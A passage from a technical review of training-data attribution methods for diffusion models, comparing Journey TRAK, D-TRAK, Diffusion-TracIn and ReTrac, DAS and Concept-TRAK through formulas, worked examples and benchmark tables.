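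The natural output function would be the likelihood that the model generates these endings. That is expensive, because each ending can take hundreds of runs of the network and the gradient of an exact likelihood is costly too. Georgiev and colleagues therefore replace the endings with one estimate of the clean image. Solving the noising formula for x, with the network's prediction in place of the true noise, gives

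x̂_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

This approximates the average of the possible endings. They then replace the likelihood with a loss. They add new noise to x̂_t at the level of timestep t and sum the squared errors of the noise prediction over 20 draws:

f_t = Σᵢ ‖εᵢ − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x̂_t + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · εᵢ, t)‖².

Up to a constant factor, f_t is an estimate of L_t(x̂_t; θ). It differs from the simple loss of the final image because it uses one timestep instead of all of them, and an estimated clean image instead of the final image.

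Only the query side changes. The training images keep the gradient of the simple loss, averaged over random timesteps and draws of noise, and the Gram matrix is computed from these gradients. This makes sense because all timesteps share one set of parameters, so training on an image at t = 900 can change the network's output at t = 400. It also saves compute, since the training gradients and Gram matrix can be reused for every step. Both sides use gradients of a loss, so a positive score means that the training image lowers f_t.

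The output function can also be limited to part of the image. Georgiev and colleagues mask the squared error so that only a chosen patch of pixels counts. They tried this at step 400 on images generated by a text-to-image model trained on MS COCO. Judging by eye, they found that selecting the patches containing different objects identified training images relevant to those objects.

### How the top examples change during generation

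For one generated picture of a horse, Georgiev and colleagues resumed generation from various denoising steps and used a classifier to count how many of the final images showed horses. The share rose steeply between steps 650 and 500. At around step 575, the training images with the highest attribution scores began to show horses. After step 500, when almost every final image showed a horse, the training images with the most negative scores also began to show horses.

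This seems odd, because a negative score should mean that an image pushes generation away from the result. The proposed explanation is that by then no training image could turn the picture into something other than a horse, but details such as the colour of its coat were still undecided. A training image of a brown horse could therefore still push generation away from a white one, while a photograph of a truck no longer mattered.

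A training image's attribution score can change greatly between denoising steps. For a generated image of a red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score in the early steps, while the shape of the car was forming. It had the lowest score in later steps, possibly because of the background. Averaging the scores over all steps could make this photograph look unimportant.

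Across 100 generated images, the rank correlation between the scores at two steps fell as the steps moved apart, and was close to zero at a distance of about 500 steps. Georgiev and colleagues also counted how many images had a training image among the top K at one step and the bottom K at another, and found about the share that random scores would produce. They conclude that a high rank at one step does not make a low rank at another less likely. But very noisy scores would give the same count, so it is weak evidence that influence really changes sign, and retraining is a better check.

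There is a simple reason to expect influence to vary with the noise level. Zhao and colleagues start from the formula for the best possible denoiser on a finite training set. A network that matched this formula would move x_t towards a weighted average of the training images, where the weight of image xᵢ is proportional to

exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t))).

Suppose that images have a single pixel, the training set contains the values 1 and −1, and x_t is 0.8. With heavy noise, at ᾱ_t = 0.01, the two training images get weights of 54% and 46%. With light noise, at ᾱ_t = 0.99, the image with value 1 gets almost all the weight. In real images, differences add up over many pixels, so the weight concentrates at much higher noise levels than in this example. A network that followed the formula exactly could only reproduce its training images, which is why Zhao and colleagues use a version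 that works on patches. The formula is therefore only a guide to the trend in trained networks.

### Testing the scores step by step

Georgiev and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of CIFAR-10, did the same for MS COCO, and measured f_t at every hundredth step to compute an LDS for each of those steps. They compared Journey TRAK with two similarity measures, one based on pixels and one on CLIP's image vectors. On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity was competitive, especially near the start of generation. Only Journey TRAK predicted the retrained models' outputs throughout generation on both datasets. The comparison included no other gradient-based method, so it doesn't show whether step-specific scores beat whole-image scores at a given step.

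Their removal test changes the model only where the scores apply. For each of 50 generated images, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores at step 400 and retrained the model. They then resumed generation from x₄₀₀, using the retrained model between steps 400 and 300 and the original model for the remaining steps. Replacing the model for a single step would have had too little effect to measure. They generated 5,000 endings this way and compared them with 5,000 from the original model using FID, a distance between two sets of images based on the features of an image classifier. At all three removal sizes, removing the images with the highest Journey TRAK scores changed the endings more than removing the most similar images did.

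A further test removes the images with the highest scores at step 300, retrains on the remaining CIFAR-10 images, and generates the finished picture again from the start with the same random seed. Separately trained models tend to produce nearly the same picture from the same seed, so a large change suggests that the missing images were responsible. Across 60 pictures, removing Journey TRAK's choices again changed the pixels more than removing the most similar images. Scores from one step can therefore contain information about the finished picture, even though scores from distant steps disagree.

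### The low score in D-TRAK's tables

Journey TRAK did worse than TRAK in the D-TRAK paper's tests with 100 timesteps. The gap was widest on generated ArtBench-2 images, where Journey TRAK's LDS was 11.41% and TRAK's was 20.02%. To get one score per training image, Zheng and colleagues averaged Journey TRAK's scores over the 50 generation steps, then tested this average against the simple loss of the finished image.

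But Journey TRAK's scores predict f_t, which involves a different image at each step. A retrained model may be good at denoising the blurred estimates from early in generation and still have a high loss on the final picture, or the reverse. Averaging also combines rankings that have little in common and cancels the effects of training images whose influence changes sign between steps, like the red car on grass. Zheng and colleagues say the low score is to be expected, because the method was designed for the noisy images along the generation path.

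Their version also differs from the original in using one model, whereas Georgiev and colleagues averaged over 100 models on CIFAR-10. As printed, its formula applies the loss to the noisy image x_t instead of the clean estimate x̂_t. If the code does the same, the scores are even further from the original output function. The result is evidence against averaging step-specific scores to explain a finished image, but it doesn't test how well the method explains single steps.

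(Journey TRAK did beat TRAK on two datasets with 10 timesteps, but its query side always used 50 gradients, so it probably had five times as many there as TRAK did.)

A fairer comparison would measure f_t on the retrained models and compute every method's query gradient at the same step. It could also include the squared norm of the noise prediction at that step as a feature function, to test whether D-TRAK's advantage holds for a single step.

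### Gradients that are large at some timesteps

Even someone who wants one score for the finished image, rather than one for each step, has to choose which timesteps to use for the gradients. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li et al., 2024) shows how this choice can go wrong. It builds on TracIn, which has no inverse Gram matrix. Each time gradient descent uses a training image z, it moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To first order, this lowers the loss on a query z′ by η∇L(z′)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn sums these reductions over training or, to save compute, over a few saved checkpoints.

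Diffusion-TracIn, an extension of TracIn to diffusion models, averages the query's gradient over many timesteps and draws of noise. For a training image, it uses only the timestep and noise sampled for that image at the checkpoint during training. This is faithful to what happened during training, but it makes the score depend on a random draw.

The timestep drawn for each training image matters because gradient length varies strongly with the timestep. On a model trained on 10,000 ArtBench paintings, gradients were longest at the noisier timesteps. For 50 random training images, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between how close an image's training timestep was to the timestep where its gradient is longest and how high its gradient length ranked in the training set. They then took 500 images with attribution scores near zero and recomputed each score as if training had drawn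 the timestep with the longest gradient. These images rose an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000 when ranked by the size of their scores.

It is not clear why noisy timesteps have longer gradients. The gradient at one timestep is 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀJ, so its length depends on the prediction error ε_θ − ε and the Jacobian J. The error is usually largest when there is little noise, because faint noise is hard to tell apart from fine detail. It is small when the input is almost pure noise, because the network can nearly copy the input. The error alone would therefore make gradients longest at the cleanest timesteps, so the Jacobian must be larger at noisy timesteps or line up better with the error. Xie and colleagues suspect a link to earlier findings that networks learn overall structure at noisy timesteps and detail at cleaner ones, but they don't offer a theory.

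Models trained on Tiny ImageNet, CelebA and CIFAR-10 also had much longer gradients in some range of timesteps, but the range differed between models. This pattern fades as training converges, so it should matter less for methods that use only the final checkpoint.

### A two-timestep example

Suppose there are only two timesteps, 100 and 900. Each image's gradient has the same direction at both but is ten times as long at 900. Training sampled timestep 100 for image A and timestep 900 for image B.

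| Image | Gradient at t = 100 | Gradient at t = 900 | Gradient that Diffusion-TracIn uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (0.28, 0.96) | (2.8, 9.6) | (2.8, 9.6) |
| Query 1 | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (5.5, 0) |
| Query 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (0, 5.5) |

For query 1, A scores 5.5 × 0.8 = 4.4 and B scores 5.5 × 2.8 = 15.4. If training had drawn the same timestep for both, A would have scored higher, by 4.4 to 1.54 or 44 to 15.4 depending on the timestep. For query 2, A scores 3.3 and B scores 52.8. B therefore ranks first for both queries, although they have nothing in common.

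Diffusion-ReTrac, the correction that Xie and colleagues propose, divides the training image's gradient and the query's gradient at each timestep by their own lengths before taking the inner product. In the example, both query gradients become unit vectors. A now scores 0.8 and B scores 0.28 for query 1, while A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.96 for query 2. The highest-scoring training image for each query is the one whose gradient is closest in direction to the query's.

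An inverse Gram matrix would not reliably solve the problem, because it cancels only a factor that all examples share, and here the factor of ten applies to B but not A.

Whether Diffusion-TracIn's ranking is a mistake depends on whether it is meant to describe individual updates or the whole of training. If training drew timestep 900 for B, that update did move the parameters ten times as far. But training draws a new timestep for each image in every epoch, and over 200 epochs these differences mostly even out. If gradient lengths of 1 and 10 are equally likely, the average length over 200 draws varies by only about 6% between images, compared with about 41% for one draw at each of four checkpoints. The error therefore comes largely from using a few random draws to represent all of training. Averaging each training image's gradient over many timesteps, as TRAK does, should remove most of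 it without normalisation.

Results from Zheng and colleagues fit this. In their experiments, every training image uses the same evenly spaced timesteps, and normalising the averaged gradients makes little difference. On generated ArtBench-2 images with 100 timesteps, normalising raised TracIn's LDS by 0.4 points and lowered TRAK's by 0.2. Neither normalised version treats each timestep separately, so neither is an exact test of Diffusion-ReTrac.

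### What Diffusion-ReTrac improves

Xie and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros from MNIST. The highest-scoring training images for an aeroplane or a zero should be of the same kind. Diffusion-TracIn and Diffusion-ReTrac both achieved this for zeros. For aeroplanes, Diffusion-TracIn often ranked zeros at the top, and most of these zeros had training timesteps at or near the timestep with the largest gradient norm. Aeroplanes made up 84% of its 200 highest-scoring images, compared with 95% for Diffusion-ReTrac.

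However, aeroplanes make up 96% of this training set, so choosing images at random would do about as well as Diffusion-ReTrac. The aeroplane result therefore shows that normalisation removes a large error, but not that the method finds the right aeroplanes. The zeros are a stronger test, because random choice would pick a zero only 4% of the time.

Another experiment measures how often the same training images score highest for different queries. It combines the top images for 16 queries into one list and reports what fraction of the list is distinct.

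| Dataset | Diffusion-TracIn, top 10 | Diffusion-ReTrac, top 10 | Diffusion-TracIn, top 100 | Diffusion-ReTrac, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.6% | 90.0% | 43.9% | 82.3% |
| CelebA | 31.3% | 95.6% | 26.9% | 87.6% |
| ArtBench-2 | 29.3% | 81.2% | 24.8% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 85.6% | 63.6% | 76.8% |

On CelebA, only about 50 different photographs filled the 160 places in Diffusion-TracIn's top-ten lists, while about 153 filled Diffusion-ReTrac's. That much repetition is a bad sign for a method meant to explain individual pictures. But a higher share of distinct images does not necessarily mean better attribution, since lists of 100 images drawn at random from ArtBench's 10,000 would be about 93% distinct.

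Normalisation also removes useful information, because some images have long gradients for reasons unrelated to the timestep. Xie and colleagues tried to keep this information with a method they call guided normalisation. It measures all the gradients at one fixed timestep, so that any remaining differences in length come from the images, and uses those differences to decide how much to shrink each gradient. The results fell between those of the other two methods, and they did not find the improvement convincing.

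Some tests do not reveal the bias. When each image's influence on itself was used to identify the 200 zeros as outliers, Diffusion-TracIn ranked 88% of them in the top 200, slightly more than Diffusion-ReTrac's 84.5%. Outliers have large gradients, so favouring large gradients does not hurt performance on this task.

None of these experiments retrains the model without the chosen images or computes an LDS, so they show that Diffusion-ReTrac gives more specific rankings, but not that these rankings predict the effect of removing data. Normalisation cannot replace the Gram matrix, and on CIFAR-2 it did not improve the low LDS of plain gradient similarity.

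### How many timesteps are enough

Xie and colleagues found that using 50 evenly spaced timesteps for the query's gradient was almost as good as using all 1,000. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation above 0.99, and the computation took about 28 seconds instead of 509. With one timestep per checkpoint, the correlation fell to about 0.73.

This seems to conflict with the D-TRAK experiments, where TRAK's LDS kept rising between 100 and 1,000 timesteps, but the two results measure different things. Xie and colleagues vary only the query side and test whether a score that takes less compute agrees with the full version of the same score. LDS measures how well the score predicts the behavior of retrained models, and in the D-TRAK experiments the number of timesteps also changes the training gradients and the Gram matrix. Inverting that matrix also enlarges small errors in directions where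 the gradients are weak, so TRAK may need more precise gradients than TracIn.

### Timestep weights change the output

A general loss for one image has the form Σ_t w_t L_t(x; θ), with a weight w_t for each timestep. Equal weights give the simple loss, and the weights from the previous section give the variational bound. Putting all the weight on one timestep gives Journey TRAK's output, except that Journey TRAK also changes the image. Averaging over 50 evenly spaced timesteps approximates the simple loss. Diffusion-ReTrac changes the weights by dividing each query gradient by its length. This is the same as setting w_t to one over that length, so the scores are for a loss that gives more weight to timesteps with short gradients.

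How much each timestep contributes depends partly on a convention, the choice of loss. *Timestep Weighting* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, shows this for flow-matching models, in which the network predicts the direction from the noise to the clean image. This prediction also gives an estimate of the noise and an estimate of the clean image, each with its own squared error. If s is the share of the clean image in its mixture with noise, the squared error of the noise estimate is s² times that of the direction, and the squared error of the clean-image estimate is (1 − s)² times that of the direction. At s = 0.9 these factors are 0.81 and 0.01, and at s = 0.1 they are 0.01 and 0.81. For the same network and image, the noise loss therefore gives the cleaner timestep 81 times the weight of the noisier one, relative to the direction loss, while the clean-image loss gives it 1/81 of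 the weight. So a large gradient at a timestep can reflect the choice of loss as much as the data.

Equal weights are not necessarily the best choice either. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) studies models that classify an image by finding the caption with the lowest denoising loss, which is much the same quantity that attribution uses. Its learned weights emphasised early, middle or late timesteps depending on the task. They helped Stable Diffusion SD3-m considerably but the older SD2.0 very little. Li and colleagues learn attribution weights for groups of parameters rather than timesteps, and they report gains for TRAK, D-TRAK and Journey TRAK. A similar procedure could learn weights for timesteps. If the aim is to predict the simple loss, though, these weights should be used only to improve the feature function, leaving the measured output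 unchanged.

Work on attribution in flow-matching models is at an early stage. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) attributes images to clusters of training data with a closed-form method, which works only when the path from noise to data is a straight line. Its rankings differed between models trained with different seeds. The paper also notes that flow-matching models may be so stable that their outputs change only when a lot of data is removed. If so, the effect of a few images on a single step would be even harder to measure by retraining.

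Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, compare images without first reducing the steps to one number, so they don't have to choose weights. At each selected step, they run the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the prompt of interest and once with a reference prompt that differs in one factor, such as colour. They record the difference in the network's internal activations and join these differences from all selected steps into one long vector. They then compare the query's vector with those of the training images, using the inverse of a damped matrix much like TRAK's Gram matrix but built from activations instead of gradients.

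In one experiment, a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles was asked for red triangles, which it had never seen. When the query was about shape, 92% of the proposed method's top ten images were triangles, compared with 34% for TRAK and 1% for D-TRAK. D-TRAK chose almost all circles, perhaps because it matched the query's colour and every red training image was a circle. Neither TRAK nor D-TRAK received information about which factor mattered, so, like Journey TRAK in the D-TRAK tables, they were tested on a task they were not designed for. The score also measures whether the chosen images have the right shape, not whether removing them would change the model. And because the proposed method both keeps the steps separate and contrasts two prompts, this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from separating the steps.

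## Attributing a shift in the noise prediction or a single concept

D-TRAK changes the function inside the attribution formula, but its scores still predict the simple loss. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the loss is the wrong thing to predict. It aims to measure how a generated picture would change if a training image were missing, by directly comparing the noise predictions of models trained with and without that image. *Concept-TRAK* narrows the question to one element of the picture, such as a copyrighted character.

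### Same loss, different predictions

Two models can make very different noise predictions and still have the same simple loss, because the loss measures only how far each prediction is from the added noise. Comparing losses is therefore an indirect way to compare the models.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the added noise is (1.0, −0.5) and the model predicts (0.9, −0.7). Suppose a model retrained without one training image predicts (1.1, −0.3).

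| Quantity | Original model | Retrained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction | (0.9, −0.7) | (1.1, −0.3) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Simple loss | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Squared norm | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |

Both pixels of the prediction move, but neither the simple loss nor the squared norm changes. Lin and colleagues criticise the squared norm for this too, because it reduces a prediction with many entries to one number. They still think that it improves on the loss by leaving out the added noise, and that this explains D-TRAK's success. But D-TRAK's scores barely predict the squared norm of retrained models' predictions, so a better target can't be the reason for its success.

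Write a for the original prediction and b for the retrained one. The change in loss is then

‖a − ε‖² − ‖b − ε‖² = ‖a − b‖² + 2(a − b)·(b − ε).

The first term on the right is the squared shift in the prediction, which is what Lin and colleagues want to measure. The second is a cross term that depends on the added noise. In the example, the two terms are 0.20 and −0.20, so they cancel.

Scores based on the squared shift, unlike those based on the loss, are never negative. A training image therefore gets a positive score whether it makes the model better or worse at denoising the query. That may be fine for finding influential images, but it is less suitable for deciding whom to pay.

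Lin and colleagues tested whether changes in generated images correlate more strongly with changes in the noise prediction or in the loss. They generated 60 images from a CIFAR-2 model, then regenerated each one after retraining without 1,000 random training images. The distance between the two versions of an image correlated at 0.485 with the difference in noise predictions and at 0.257 with the difference in loss. The two pairs with the smallest difference in loss (0.0007) were among the five with the largest distances. With 60 pairs, the correlations are imprecise (the 95% intervals are about 0.26 to 0.66 and 0.00 to 0.48). The comparison also somewhat favours the noise prediction, because the sampler builds each image from noise predictions.

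They also describe an extreme case. A model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat, and after retraining without cats it generates a dog from the same seed. The loss on the dog may well equal the loss on the cat. But this compares losses on two different images, and an output function in attribution always uses the same query. A model that has never seen a cat should be worse at denoising the original cat image, so its loss on that query should rise.

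### From a divergence to a score

The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts a Gaussian distribution for the slightly less noisy image. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so comparing two models at one step comes down to

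‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ∖i(x_t, t)‖²,

where θ∖i are the parameters after retraining without image i. DAS averages this over noised copies of the query. It gives every timestep equal weight, which is an approximation, because the exact divergence has uneven weights like those in the variational bound.

The next approximation linearises the network to avoid retraining it. The shift in the prediction is then about J(θ* − θ*∖i), where J is the Jacobian on the query. One Newton step estimates the change in parameters, as in TRAK, but for squared error instead of logistic regression. The Hessian of this loss is a sum of products JⱼᵀJⱼ over training images, plus a term containing the network's own second derivatives. DAS uses the Gauss–Newton approximation, which drops the latter term.

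The Newton step also treats each timestep as a separate problem. It assumes that the training gradients at timestep t add up to zero after training. But training minimises a sum over all timesteps, so only the total gradient has to be zero. The gradients at t = 100 and t = 900, for example, could be large and opposite.

For one timestep and one draw of noise, the result is

τ(z)ᵢ = ‖g(z)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)‖²,

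where g is the gradient of the noise prediction, G stacks the gradients of the training images, and hᵢ is the leverage of image i. The residual rᵢ = ε_θ − ε is the prediction error on the training image. It acts as a training-side weight, which D-TRAK sets to 1.

In this formula, Lin and colleagues treat g as a single vector with one entry per parameter, but the derivative of the noise prediction for a CIFAR image is a Jacobian with 3,072 rows. They also use a formula for deleting one row from a regression, although deleting an image deletes 3,072 rows. With the whole Jacobian, the product of gradient and residual is Jᵢᵀ(ε_θ − ε), which is half the gradient of the simple loss on the training image. The loss therefore still appears on the training side, and the objection to it applies only to the query.

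To get a single vector, an implementation has to reduce the noise prediction to a number before differentiating, and later papers disagree about which number DAS uses. *Concept-TRAK* describes it as the 1-norm of the noise prediction, while *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* describes it as the denoising loss, which DAS is supposed to replace.

Two more approximations make the method practical to compute. DAS projects the gradients randomly, as TRAK does, and it averages the gradients and the residuals over timesteps separately before combining them once. Averaging them separately ignores any tendency for long gradients and large errors to occur at the same timestep.

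### A higher LDS, measured on the loss

Lin and colleagues tested DAS on the same five datasets as the D-TRAK paper. Each cell shows the LDS on held-out images, then the LDS on generated images.

| Dataset | TRAK, 100 timesteps | D-TRAK, 100 timesteps | DAS, 10 timesteps | DAS, 100 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 23.59 / 15.87% | 33.74 / 25.67% | 33.90 / 20.88% | 43.08 / 30.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.62 / 10.33% | 20.56 / 16.11% | 24.74 / 15.24% | 33.23 / 23.69% |
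| CelebA | 20.02 / 14.71% | 28.69 / 21.47% | 29.38 / 28.73% | 33.79 / 30.68% |
| ArtBench-2 | 27.28 / 20.02% | 32.38 / 26.53% | 37.96 / 30.81% | 40.77 / 32.31% |
| ArtBench-5 | 21.03 / 19.54% | 27.46 / 23.85% | 35.33 / 31.74% | 37.67 / 32.77% |

With 100 timesteps, DAS scores 5 to 13 points higher than D-TRAK. DAS with 10 timesteps still beats D-TRAK with 100 in eight of the ten comparisons.

Lin and colleagues' figures for TRAK and D-TRAK match the 2023 ones to the second decimal, so they probably come from the earlier paper. Reusing them could matter, since D-TRAK's LDS on generated CIFAR-2 images was 15 points lower in Li and colleagues' independent benchmark. But Lin and colleagues also report a variant of D-TRAK with normalised gradients, which is not in the 2023 results. Its LDS on held-out CIFAR-2 images is close to the original D-TRAK's, so their benchmark is probably comparable to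 the 2023 one, at least on CIFAR-2.

All these tests measure the simple loss, which Lin and colleagues argue against using. If anything, this should favour TRAK over DAS, since TRAK takes its gradients from the same loss. But it means the table can show only that DAS is better at predicting the simple loss, not that it has a better target.

Lin and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the squared shift and the change in loss rank retrained models in the same order. They expand the change in loss as above (with the wrong sign on the cross term) and claim that the cross term is zero by the orthogonality principle, under which the error of the best possible predictor is uncorrelated with any function of its input. But the principle concerns averages over all images and all noise, not a single query. It also applies only to the best possible predictor, and a network retrained on half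 of a small dataset is not the best possible predictor.

The argument would also lead to false conclusions. If the cross term were zero, the original model would never have a lower loss than a retrained one, so training on half the data could never increase the loss. Every shift in the prediction would also change the loss, which contradicts the objection that DAS starts from.

A direct test would measure the squared shift itself on the retrained models, which already exist, so it would need no new training. One difficulty is that squared shifts aren't additive. If removing either of two photographs shifts the prediction by v, then in the linear approximation removing both shifts it by 2v. The squared shift is then 4‖v‖², while the two separate squared shifts sum to 2‖v‖². Lin and colleagues list the assumption of additive influence among their limitations.

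The removal test is closer to what DAS is meant to measure, because it counts any change in the picture. Lin and colleagues ran Zheng and colleagues' version of the test on two of the datasets, removing 1,000 training images.

| Dataset | Measure | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | Distance | 5.90 | 8.97 | 10.58 |
| CIFAR-2 | CLIP similarity | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| ArtBench-2 | Distance | 168.37 | 187.61 | 203.76 |
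| ArtBench-2 | CLIP similarity | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

(The paper's text assigns the two CLIP similarities for DAS to the opposite datasets, apparently by mistake.)

The distance for DAS is 18% larger than D-TRAK's on CIFAR-2 and 9% larger on ArtBench-2. This supports the new target better than the LDS does, although part of the advantage may come from DAS scores having no sign. The top 1,000 images under DAS can include some with a strong negative influence, which the other two methods rank at the bottom.

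### What else separates DAS from D-TRAK

Less noisy gradients don't explain DAS's gain over D-TRAK. If they did, the gap should shrink as both methods average over more timesteps, as the gap between TRAK and D-TRAK did. But on held-out CIFAR-2 images, the gap was 8 points with 10 timesteps and 11 points with either 100 or 1,000.

Normalisation doesn't explain it either. Lin and colleagues left it out of their main comparison, and adding it raised DAS by at most 1.2 points and D-TRAK by at most 1.3.

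The remaining differences between DAS and D-TRAK are the function differentiated, the residual weight, the leverage and the final squaring. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the 1-norm did about as well as D-TRAK's squared norm, and the simple loss did much worse. So whether DAS differentiates the 1-norm or the simple loss, most of its advantage over D-TRAK must come from something else. Leverage is an unlikely source, because it made no difference to TRAK's LDS on the cat-and-dog classifier and the published DAS algorithm omits it from the last line.

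That leaves the residual weight and the squaring, neither of which Lin and colleagues tested separately. Squaring could matter more than it seems to, because it turns a score ten times as large as another into one a hundred times as large. The many small scores, which are mostly noise, then count for less in the sum. Tong and colleagues found that TRAK's approximations preserve the gap between strong and weak influences better than they preserve the exact ranking, and squaring widens that gap. It should help if the strongest influences on a query mostly have the same sign. Anyone with D-TRAK scores could test this by squaring them and recomputing the LDS.

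One of the shortcuts for saving compute gives this idea some support. Lin and colleagues computed DAS for only the 1,000 training images most similar to the query according to CLIP, and set the other 4,000 scores to zero. The LDS on held-out images fell from 42.26% to 37.75%, still well above D-TRAK's, so most of what DAS predicts comes from a fifth of the training set. Using gradients from only the up-blocks, the part of the network that rebuilds the image, lowered the LDS about as much, to 37.90%.

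### A function for the concept and another for the training image

Suppose a model draws Pikachu in pencil. Whoever owns the character wants to know which training images taught the model to draw Pikachu, but TRAK tends to return other pencil drawings, because it explains the whole image. *Concept-TRAK* uses the influence-function score

∇L_concept(c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_train(xᵢ),

with one function for the query and another for each training image xᵢ. The query function has to isolate the concept c from everything else in the picture. A training image affects the model as a whole, whether or not it contains the concept, so its function describes what learning that image does to the model. Strictly, the derivation ties the training side to the loss that training really used, and the method departs from it by changing that side as well.

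Both functions have the form

‖sg[ε_θ + d] − ε_θ‖²,

where sg ("stop gradient") means that differentiation treats the bracket as a constant. The value is always ‖d‖², so it would make no sense as a measured output. Only its gradient matters, and that is −2dᵀJ. As with the simple loss and the squared norm, choosing the function amounts to choosing a weight for each row of the Jacobian.

For the query, d is the difference between two noise predictions for the same noisy image,

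d = ε_θ(x_t; c) − ε_θ(x_t; c₋).

Let c be the full prompt, "pencil drawing of Pikachu", and c₋ the prompt without the concept, "pencil drawing". If the predictions for two pixels are (0.9, −0.7) with the full prompt and (0.9, −0.2) without "Pikachu", then d = (0, −0.5). The first pixel gets no weight because removing "Pikachu" doesn't change its prediction. Classifier-free guidance uses differences like this to make generated images follow their prompts more closely.

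For a training image, d comes from the estimate x̂_t of the clean image. It is the gradient of ‖x̂_t − xᵢ‖² with respect to the noisy image, so it points in the direction that moves the estimate away from the training image fastest. *Concept-TRAK* presents this as an alternative to the simple loss, but the two are closely related. From the formula for x̂_t,

x̂_t − xᵢ = −√((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) · (ε_θ − ε).

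The new weights are therefore the prediction error from the simple loss, multiplied by the derivative of the clean-image estimate with respect to the noisy image. This derivative should filter out random speckle, because the network removes most speckle added to the noisy image and the estimate hardly changes. A change that looks like part of a picture has a larger effect on the estimate. This fits the paper's aim of keeping only directions along which realistic images vary.

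### The claim about random noise

According to *Concept-TRAK*, the ordinary loss is a poor feature function because the noise ε and the noisy image x_t are both random, so a single gradient is a bad estimate of the average and a reliable estimate takes many samples. A perfect estimate, according to the paper, would use the ordinary loss with infinitely many samples. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, think the loss is the wrong target however precisely one estimates it.

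The method removes this randomness with DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic image sampler backwards from the training image to get a single noisy version at each timestep. For the query, it uses the noisy images produced while generating that picture. It scales the gradient at each timestep to unit length before averaging, much as Diffusion-ReTrac does.

The best test of the claim is an ablation on Attribution by Customization (AbC), a benchmark in which a text-to-image model learns a new concept from a few example images. *Concept-TRAK* freezes Stable Diffusion's weights and learns only a new word for the prompt. The attribution method must then find the examples among 100,000 web images. Recall@10 is the share of the examples that it ranks in its top ten. The ablation adds one change at a time and uses 48 generated images.

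| Version | Recall@10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK with the simple loss | 0.040 | |
| Concept function for the query | 0.261 | 0.221 |
| New function for the training images | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| DDIM inversion | 0.564 | 0.229 |
| Unit-length gradients | 0.955 | 0.391 |

Normalisation gives the largest gain, 43% of the total. Changing the target, the paper's main idea, gives 24%, about the same as removing the random noise with DDIM inversion. The new training function gives 8%. So noise seems to matter here, but it accounts for less than half of the total gain, even if we attribute all the gains from DDIM inversion and the training function to it.

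The order of the steps could change these shares. Normalisation may do more once the other changes are in place, and there is no result for the simple loss with normalisation alone. This omission matters because normalisation needs neither a new target nor less noise. Normalisation added very little to DAS and D-TRAK in the LDS experiments, though those experiments used much smaller models and normalised over timesteps slightly differently.

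AbC also does not measure influence in this set-up. The weights are frozen, so the example images changed only the new word. If the gradients are with respect to the weights, as they seem to be, removing an example could not change those weights. High recall shows that the method recognises the learned concept in the examples, but not that it estimates their effect on the model.

### Tests that check what the images contain

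*Concept-TRAK* reports no LDS results. One reason is that training a text-to-image model on MS COCO to a barely useful standard takes about 8 GPU-days, and an LDS needs dozens of models. Another is that a model may keep a concept until almost all examples of it are gone, so the effect of removing examples is far from linear. (LDS uses random subsets of the data, although the paper describes it as removing the most influential half.) *Concept-TRAK* instead checks whether the ten highest-scoring training images contain the target concept.

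In the simplest test, the model trains on 10,000 pictures of blue triangles and red or blue circles, and then generates red triangles, which it never saw in training. Another test uses CelebA-HQ faces, leaving out every smiling man with glasses. The table shows the average precision over the concepts. The last column is the highest average that any method could reach if it gave the same ranking for every concept.

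| Generated images | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK | TRAK | Limit for one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, familiar combinations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shapes, new combination | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Faces, familiar combinations | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, new combination | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

No training image is both red and a triangle, so each one can match at most one of the two concepts. Similarly, each face can match at most two of the three concepts. DAS reaches this limit in both tests. Its low scores on new combinations are therefore due to its receiving no information about the concept, not to the quality of its gradients. *Concept-TRAK* acknowledges that the other methods were not designed for this task.

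For red triangles, D-TRAK's top images were all triangles, but in a similar experiment by Zhang and colleagues, its top images were almost all circles, so the attribute it follows must depend on details of the set-up. On faces, D-TRAK did much worse than TRAK, even for familiar combinations where one ranking would be enough. The squared norm's advantage in LDS doesn't extend to this kind of test.

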